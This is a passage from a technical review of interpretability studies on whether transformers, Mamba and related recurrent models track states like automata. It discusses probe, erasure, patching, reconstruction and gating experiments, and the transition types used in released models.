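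Removing many directions damages a network regardless of what they contain, so each result needs a control that removes the same number of random directions. Jiang reports each loss as a fraction of the network's accuracy above chance. For example, chance on parity is 50%, so a network that falls from 99% to 55% has lost 44 of its 49 points above chance, a loss of 0.90.

The table gives these losses for the four-layer networks, with the random control in brackets.

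| Network | Parity | S3 | Bracket depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.945 (0.001) | 0.968 (0.039) | 0.932 (0.586) |
| Mamba | 0.464 (0.000) | 0.974 (0.010) | 0.699 (0.307) |
| Mamba-2 | 0.972 (0.000) | 0.981 (0.021) | 0.850 (0.354) |

On parity and S3, erasure usually destroyed nearly all of the network's ability to do the task, while random deletions had little effect. The bracket results are harder to interpret because erasing depth meant removing most of the 128 dimensions, and removing that many at random also hurt performance.

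Mamba's loss of 0.46 on parity is the exception, and it varied widely across the four seeds (standard deviation 0.40). Jiang does not treat it as a property of Mamba, since the pretrained Pythia results varied almost as much.

The large losses on parity and S3, though, are not evidence of how the models calculated the state. Jiang erased the state at the first layer where the probe is close to its best accuracy, which for these tasks is the last layer. Only a normalization and an output layer follow. If the output layer is linear, as it usually is, it is unlikely to recover a state that no linear probe can find, so a large loss is almost guaranteed.

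The 0.46 is then the surprising result. The erasure may have been incomplete in some seeds, or the final normalization, which is nonlinear, may have made a remaining trace of parity usable. Jiang says removing information stored in a nonlinear form is still an open problem.

### Partial erasure in pretrained models

In the pretrained models, with 768 dimensions per layer, Jiang allowed up to 256 deleted directions. The erasure layers varied with the seed.

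| Task and model | Layers | Probe accuracy before and after | Loss | Loss from random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 23–24 of 24 | 98%, 64% | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 10–12 of 12 | 98%, 54% | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Brackets, Mamba-130M | 21–24 of 24 | 99%, 49% | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Brackets, Pythia-160M | 7–11 of 12 | 99%, 42% | 0.92 | 0.42 |

Mamba-130M lost 0.02% of its ability on parity when Jiang deleted one direction, but 89% when he deleted about 255. The model represented parity redundantly, so deleting one direction had almost no effect.

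However, the erasure was incomplete. Only four of the 16 fine-tuned models reached chance before the limit, so the cause of part of Mamba's loss is unclear. Mamba's accuracy on parity was about 99% before the intervention, and a loss of 0.89 leaves it at about 56%. A new probe could still read parity with 64% accuracy. If Mamba had used the remaining information as well as the probe did, its loss would have been about 0.73. The other 0.16 or so may come from disturbing the form in which the model uses the information, a flaw that erasure was supposed to avoid.

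The difference between the two models on parity is also unreliable. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.19 for Mamba and 0.35 for Pythia, and the order of the two models was reversed on brackets.

Jiang also tested Mamba-130M with activation patching, which replaces information instead of deleting it. He ran the model on two sequences whose correct answers differed at a position in the middle. During the second run, he replaced the residual stream after layer 23 at that position with the one from the first run. This recovered 97.5% of the difference between the two runs in the score of the first run's answer on parity, and 98.4% on bracket depth. The last layer still had access to the rest of the second sequence, but this barely affected the model's answer.

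Patching after layer 24 always gives 100%, because only the normalization and output layer follow. The result at layer 23 is slightly more informative, because it shows that the vector at one position is nearly enough to determine the answer there. Jiang did not run this test on Pythia, so the results can't be used to compare the two families.

All these experiments read and change the residual stream. They can show that the answer depends on a decodable state, the third criterion for a state-machine explanation, but they do not test how the model updates that state from one position to the next. In Mamba, that update runs through the recurrent states, which Jiang did not examine.

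### Inductive bias on a line and on the Othello board

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared the families without probes in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, testing what networks learn when they have to generalize from a few examples. They trained each network to predict the next symbol. They then gave every state of the system a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network on a small number of labelled sequences, and looked at its answers on new ones. They repeated this with many random labellings.

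A network that organizes sequences by their state should give the same answer to two sequences that end in the same state, and often different answers to two that end in different states. Vafa and colleagues score these properties separately because a network that always answered 0 would have the first one perfectly. The scores don't depend on how the network encodes the state, so they are the same whether an Othello network stores discs as black and white or as mine and theirs. That choice made a large difference to the linear probes on Othello-GPT.

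The experiments used Othello and a walker on a line of two to five positions. Each table cell gives two scores, the first for treating equal states alike and the second for distinguishing different states. A perfect network scores 1 on both, and an uninformative one scores 0.

| Network | Line with 5 positions | Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.57 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 / 0.92 | 0.56 / 0.61 |
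| Transformer | 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 / 0.87 | 0.68 / 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 / 0.86 | 0.65 / 0.69 |

On the line, the transformer has the lowest score in both columns, and Vafa and colleagues report that it did consistently worse than the other models across different numbers of positions. On Othello, it was the best at treating identical boards alike but almost the worst at telling different boards apart.

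The result on the line is worth comparing with Jiang's because the two tasks are nearly the same. The walker starts at one end and never tries to step through a wall, so its position depends only on the number of steps right minus the number of steps left. Bracket depth is the same kind of count, and in Jiang's experiment the transformer's state was the easiest to read at the first layer. A state can therefore be easy for a probe to find in a network that doesn't readily use it for new tasks. But the training also differed, because Jiang's networks had to output the depth, while those of Vafa and colleagues only predicted the next step.

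Different states can have the same legal moves. On a line with five positions, the walker can step either way from positions 2, 3 and 4, so a network could treat these as one state and never predict an illegal move from them. It would need to tell them apart only to know when the walker reaches a wall. Vafa and colleagues found that all the networks, on both tasks, were more likely to confuse two states with the same legal moves than two states with different legal moves.

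When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba models trained on Othello to output the whole board, the models often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. The models seem to have recovered as much of the board as they needed to choose a move. This suggests a state machine that treats some different boards as the same state, although those boards can lead to different legal moves later in the game.

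Training on Othello did not always improve the networks' scores on this test. A transformer that learned the labels from random initial weights scored 0.71 for treating equal boards alike and 0.84 for distinguishing different ones, compared with 0.70 and 0.62 after training on 20 million games. Training may teach a network to group boards in a way that suits its original task but makes it harder to learn labels that depend on the exact board. A low score after training therefore doesn't mean that the network encodes less about the board than an untrained one.

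### Belief states in recurrent networks and transformers

States also need to be distinguished from next-symbol predictions when the state is uncertain. In a hidden Markov model, a system moves randomly between hidden states and emits symbols whose probabilities depend on those states. An observer who sees only the symbols can at best assign a probability to each hidden state. These probabilities form the belief state, which changes by a fixed rule with each new symbol. Tracking beliefs is therefore also a state-machine task, though often one with infinitely many states.

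A belief about which of three hidden states a process is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) examines a transformer trained on Mess3, a three-state process for which the possible beliefs form a fractal pattern in that triangle. A linear projection of the final residual stream closely reproduced the pattern. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that earlier work found such patterns represented linearly in both recurrent networks and transformers.

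A later result limits what the Mess3 pattern can show. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) points out that in Mess3, the beliefs and the next-symbol probabilities are linearly equivalent, so a linear probe cannot distinguish which of the two a network represents. A network trained to predict the next symbol needs those probabilities anyway.

That paper therefore tested existing language models on sequences from 40 hidden Markov models and compared each belief probe with controls, including one based on next-symbol probabilities. In processes where the beliefs contain more information than the predictions, the probes recovered more than the next-symbol control did, by roughly the amount theory predicts. In Mess3, where theory predicts no difference, there was none. These results are better evidence that the models represent more information about beliefs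 than next-symbol prediction requires.

Even so, if such patterns appear in recurrent networks as well as transformers, they are a poor guide to whether a network updates its previous belief or works out a new one at each position.

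## What the recurrent state of pretrained models holds

The erasure and patching experiments on Mamba in the previous section changed the residual stream, not the recurrent state. In a language model trained on ordinary text, the recurrent state could hold the current state of whatever the text describes, as an automaton does, or it could store a compressed record of earlier words from which the model works out an answer when it needs one.

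The two differ in what information they discard. A parity machine is in the same state after the strings 110 and 000, whereas a store keeps the strings distinct, and the ones can be counted later. The distinction isn't entirely sharp, because a store with a fixed number of slots is itself an automaton made of flip-flops. But a store with eight slots, each empty or holding one of nine words, has 100 million states, so describing the slots explains such a network better than listing the states would.

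### A failed probe on the raw state

In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) tested whether the recurrent state of the pretrained Mamba-130M could serve as a sentence summary. They left the model's weights unchanged and tested its representations on five language tasks, mostly by training small classifiers. The tasks covered sentiment, grammatical acceptability, paraphrase and similarity of meaning, and none of them requires state tracking.

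On CoLA, a set of sentences marked as acceptable or unacceptable English, the classifier that used the final recurrent state labelled all 1,043 validation sentences acceptable, including the 322 that were not. Its Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers unrelated to the truth, was 0.000 in all three runs. Classifiers that used the model's outputs instead scored about 0.25.

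Wagh and Singh argue that the classifier failed because the states of unrelated sentences pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, which made its input nearly constant. Their other results count against this explanation. On a sentiment task, a classifier using the same raw state was right 79.0% of the time, which a constant input could not produce. One of the output-based methods also had an average similarity of 0.9999 on sentence pairs, yet it scored 0.246 on CoLA.

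Vectors can have a high cosine similarity just because they share a large component. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a similarity of 0.9998, but subtracting their average leaves two vectors that point in opposite directions. The classifier first normalized each vector separately, which does not remove a component that all sentences share.

The classifier also received only part of the information in the state, because Wagh and Singh averaged the 16 numbers in each channel into one. A channel holding (1, −1, 0, …) and one holding (−1, 1, 0, …) both average to zero, but the model can produce different outputs from them because it weights the entries differently when it reads them.

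Padding may also have made the states alike. Wagh and Singh suggest that the states converge over 128 tokens, but they found the same similarity for "The cat sat on the mat", which their procedure may have padded to a fixed length. The score of zero therefore shows that one probe failed on one task with a small model. It doesn't show whether the recurrent state contains the information, or whether the state works like an automaton or a store.

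### Key-value pairs in a compressed table

A recurrent state can also look random because it stores many things on top of one another. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* works out how this happens in its models trained on key-value recall. In the simplest version, nothing in the state fades. When the layer reaches a value, it adds the product v kᵀ to the state, where v and k are vectors for the value and its key. To look up a query q, it multiplies the state by q. With two stored pairs, this gives

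(v_1 k_1ᵀ + v_2 k_2ᵀ) q = v_1 (k_1 · q) + v_2 (k_2 · q).

If the key vectors have length one and are perpendicular, the query q = k_1 returns exactly v_1. But 1,024 perpendicular vectors need 1,024 dimensions. A model with fewer dimensions has to use nearly perpendicular vectors, so every other stored pair adds a little noise to the answer. Multiplying the state by matrices computed from the model's weights undoes the compression and produces a grid with a row for each possible value and a column for each possible key, in which the stored pairs stand out.

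For a simplified one-layer Mamba with embedding size D and state size N, the paper predicts that the probability of a correct answer is about

Φ(√(DN/(F + N)) − √(2 ln V)),

where F is the number of stored pairs, V is the vocabulary size and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,024 tokens, 16 pairs and D = N = 32, the formula gives about 82%. Doubling D raises this to over 99%, and storing 64 pairs instead of 16 brings it back to 82%. The accuracy of trained models followed the predicted curve closely.

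This is good evidence for a token store, but the models learned a task that requires one. For pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, the paper reports only recall accuracy. Accuracy fell as the number of facts grew, and the model with the largest state retained the most. A limited store would behave this way, but we can't tell from accuracy alone how a model stores the facts.

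### What the short convolution does

The table works only if the layer has each key and its value together when it writes them. Mamba's short convolution can bring them together. In the hashing experiments, a simplified Mamba had nearly perfect recall with a two-token convolution and failed completely without it.

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, traced this step in small models trained from scratch. Their prompts had the form "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the correct continuation is 3. They replaced the first C with another key, so the model could no longer find the answer, and then restored activations from the original prompt one position at a time.

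In a transformer, restoring the second layer's input at the position of the value, 3, recovered the answer, so the first layer had copied information about the key to that position. A later layer then retrieved the value. This two-step method is called induction. In the largest Mamba, the same restoration left the probability of the correct answer at 5%, compared with 90% for the intact prompt. Restoring the second layer's input at the final query position recovered the full 90%, so the first layer had already done the whole lookup.

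Arora and colleagues then restored the convolution's output inside the layer. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned anything useful, the convolution had moved information about C to the next key, F, where the convolution's four-token window covers both C and 3. The recurrence then handled only longer-distance retrieval.

Mamba can do some kinds of recall without the convolution. Arora and colleagues also tested Mamba without a convolution on a task in which the distance between a key and its value varied. The model still gave the correct answer a probability of 93.4%, and restoring the value's position now recovered the answer, as in a transformer.

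The convolution covers too few tokens to track a state over a long input by itself, but the model carries a buffer of the convolution's recent inputs forward alongside the recurrent state. A researcher who transfers a recurrent state from one run to another has to transfer this buffer too, or the next few updates will mix the two runs.

### Rebuilding the text from the state

In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a passage's wording survives in models trained on ordinary text. A pretrained Mamba with fixed weights read a passage of 4 to 256 tokens. A second Mamba, trained separately for each passage length, started from the first one's recurrent states and convolution buffers and learned to reproduce the passage.

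The score measures how much the rebuilt text overlapped with the original, with 100 being perfect. For the 130-million-parameter model, it was 98.6 for passages of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 and 66.6 for 256. Larger models generally did better, especially on long passages. The 4-token score is weak evidence about the recurrent state, because the convolution buffers alone cover about four tokens. The scores for longer passages show that the state keeps far more of the wording than a small automaton would.

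The decoder is a language model, so it is not the kind of simple map that a state-machine explanation requires. It can also fill in predictable words that the state has lost. Hossain and colleagues found that the reconstructions were missing more tokens in passages that Mamba had predicted poorly, as one would expect if the decoder was filling in some of the words.

Reconstruction was worst for numbers. In news text, the small model's reconstructions omitted 50.8% of them, and those of a 1.4-billion-parameter model omitted 22.7%. For sequences of 256 random number tokens, the small model's score fell to 0.5. Hossain and colleagues connect this to how rarely each number occurs in the training data. In their sample, each number appeared 14 times on average, while a determiner such as "the" or "a" appeared about 16,000 times.

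One of their tests comes close to state tracking. They repeated a single token between 4 and 256 times and had the decoder reproduce the sequence. It produced the right token more than 90% of the time, but it consistently produced the right number of copies only when there were four. For longer sequences, it kept generating until it reached the 300-token limit.

Mamba's positive transitions could explain this, since they make the state settle under a constant input. However, the decoder was trained on ordinary text, which rarely contains such runs, so it may have failed to use a count that was present in the state.

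### Deciding what to store

Mamba is worse than transformers at retrieving facts from long texts, and researchers usually attribute this to the fixed size of its state. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) removes most of the need to store a lot in the state by naming a person before listing the entries of a phonebook, then asking for that person's number. A simple state machine could do this by remembering the name, ignoring entries until the name appears, storing the ten-digit number and ignoring the rest.

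Two pretrained Mamba-2 models, an 8-billion-parameter model from Nvidia and the 7.3-billion-parameter code model Codestral-Mamba, became less accurate at looking up entries as the phonebook grew. Adding the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the Nvidia model's accuracy on long phonebooks. The limited size of the recurrent state is unlikely to explain the errors on its own. Most tests on the Nvidia model used 150 entries, whose 1,500 digits amount to about 5,000 bits, while the recurrent state of one layer contains 1,048,576 numbers.

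To test whether the information reached the state, Yarden and colleagues replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained linear probes on the full recurrent state of each layer. The probes decoded the target's profession more easily, and from earlier layers, when the prompt marked the right entry. The model's problem therefore lay mainly in what it wrote to the state and kept there, not in how it read the state at the end. Unlike Wagh and Singh, they kept every number in the state and standardized each one across prompts. Their results show that a linear probe can read the raw recurrent state of a large pretrained model.

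Yarden and colleagues then changed the transitions themselves through the step size Δ_t, which gates what the state stores. They copied the gate values for the target's ten digits from the marked prompt into a run on the unmarked one, which raised accuracy almost to the level of the marked prompt. Copying in the other direction lowered accuracy to the unmarked level. Multiplying these gates by a large factor gave nearly perfect accuracy, while a small factor reduced it to almost zero.

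The gates are often wrong because each layer computes them from the current token's vector in the residual stream, without access to the layer's own recurrent state. A layer whose state holds the queried name cannot use that name to determine whether to store the next number, so a lower layer has to compare the names and pass the result up. Linear probes could tell the target from other entries after one or two layers in the marked prompt, but only after nearly ten in the unmarked one. The gates reflected the difference several layers after that, and by then some of the layers that matter for storage had already updated their states.

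This delay occurs because the recurrence is linear, so the transition cannot depend on the layer's previous state. The two-layer construction for S3 splits the computation between layers in the same way. A classical recurrent network can make such a decision within one layer.

The gate experiment comes closer to testing a state machine's update rule than any change to the residual stream does. The state machine here is a memory with a conditional write. Mamba can represent it, but the large models ran it unreliably. The experiment doesn't test whether these models can track a state that every input transforms, as in parity or a series of swaps.

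### How facts reach the last word

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) studied facts that a model learned in training rather than facts given in the prompt. They used 672 unfinished sentences, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that all the models they compared completed correctly. Using the sum form of the recurrence, they set the weight of chosen words in the last position's output to zero in nine consecutive layers at a time and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed.

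Removing the subject ("Beats Music") hurt most in the later middle layers of both the Mamba models and GPT-2, a transformer. Removing the words for the relation ("is owned by") mattered in the early layers of GPT-2 but in the late layers of the Mamba models. An earlier study, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), blocked the convolution and the recurrence together. In that study, blocking words other than the subject in the early middle layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 50%.

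Endy and colleagues also divided the channels by how quickly they fade. Blocking the subject's contribution in the slowest third had nearly the same effect as blocking it in all channels, and blocking it in the fastest third had almost no effect. The slow channels seem to hold information about the subject until the model uses it at the last word.

But this knockout method can hardly detect an automaton. Setting an input's weight to zero removes what the input added to the state, but its transition matrix still acts on the earlier state. In the DeltaNet layer that tracks five balls as they are swapped, only the start symbol adds anything, and every swap acts through its transition matrix. Knocking out a swap would change nothing, so the swaps would appear irrelevant even though they determine the answer. So a knockout result that fits a token store is not evidence against a state machine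 in the same model.

### Transitions in released models

In most of these pretrained models, the recurrent layers cannot track parity or permutations over inputs of unlimited length because of the transitions they use. Falcon-Mamba, which Endy and colleagues also tested, uses the original Mamba design, and the Nvidia model and Codestral-Mamba use Mamba-2.

| Released models | Transition in the recurrent layers | Parity | Permutations of five objects |
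|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M to 2.8B, Falcon-Mamba | Diagonal, between 0 and 1 | No | No |
| Nvidia's 8B Mamba-2, Codestral-Mamba | One number between 0 and 1 per head | No | No |
| Mamba-3 research models | Shrinking combined with rotation | Yes | No, if it rotates fixed pairs |
| Hybrids with Mamba-2 layers | As in Mamba-2 | No | No |
| Hybrids with Gated DeltaNet layers | Depends on the range of β | Only if β can exceed 1 | Only if β can reach about 2 |

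*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) added input-dependent rotations to overcome Mamba-2's failure at state tracking. A half turn multiplies a pair of state entries by −1, which is enough to track parity. On synthetic arithmetic tasks, Mamba-3 was nearly perfect, while Mamba-2 and a Mamba-3 without rotations did no better than guessing. Mamba-3's update also includes the previous token's input, which, together with added bias terms, lets the model work without the short convolution.

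Lahoti and colleagues trained language models with up to about 1.5 billion parameters. According to Yarden and colleagues, the open Mamba-3 models are still small research versions. A model that can represent parity may not track it reliably. In length tests by Chung and colleagues, Mamba-3 stopped tracking parity correctly after a few hundred symbols.

Most of the larger recent models are hybrids, which combine recurrent layers with attention. Lahoti and colleagues list hybrids from Nvidia, Tencent, the Kimi team and others among the large models that have adopted layers such as Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. What a Gated DeltaNet layer can track depends on the range of β, which the name does not specify, so it has to be checked in the model's code or configuration. The same check is necessary for Kimi Linear, whose recurrent layer, Kimi Delta Attention, is also related to DeltaNet. *Complex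 KDA* (2026) is an attempt to make that layer more expressive.

The attention layers in a hybrid can also solve parity up to some length, using the shortcuts that transformers learn. Correct answers from a hybrid are therefore weak evidence that its recurrent layers track anything.

These studies of pretrained models searched the recurrent state for wording, phonebook entries, facts and properties of sentences, but none looked for an automaton. Siems and colleagues came closest, in their study of the DeltaNet they trained on Python records.

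A search for an automaton's state in a released model could start with a Mamba-3 model or a hybrid whose β can exceed 1. An informative test would take the heads that seem to hold that state and replace only their recurrent states with those from another text. Later answers should then change as the automaton's would, while the model still recalls the names and numbers from its original text. Replacing all the recurrent states and convolution buffers would prove little in a model without attention, because the model would continue the other text.
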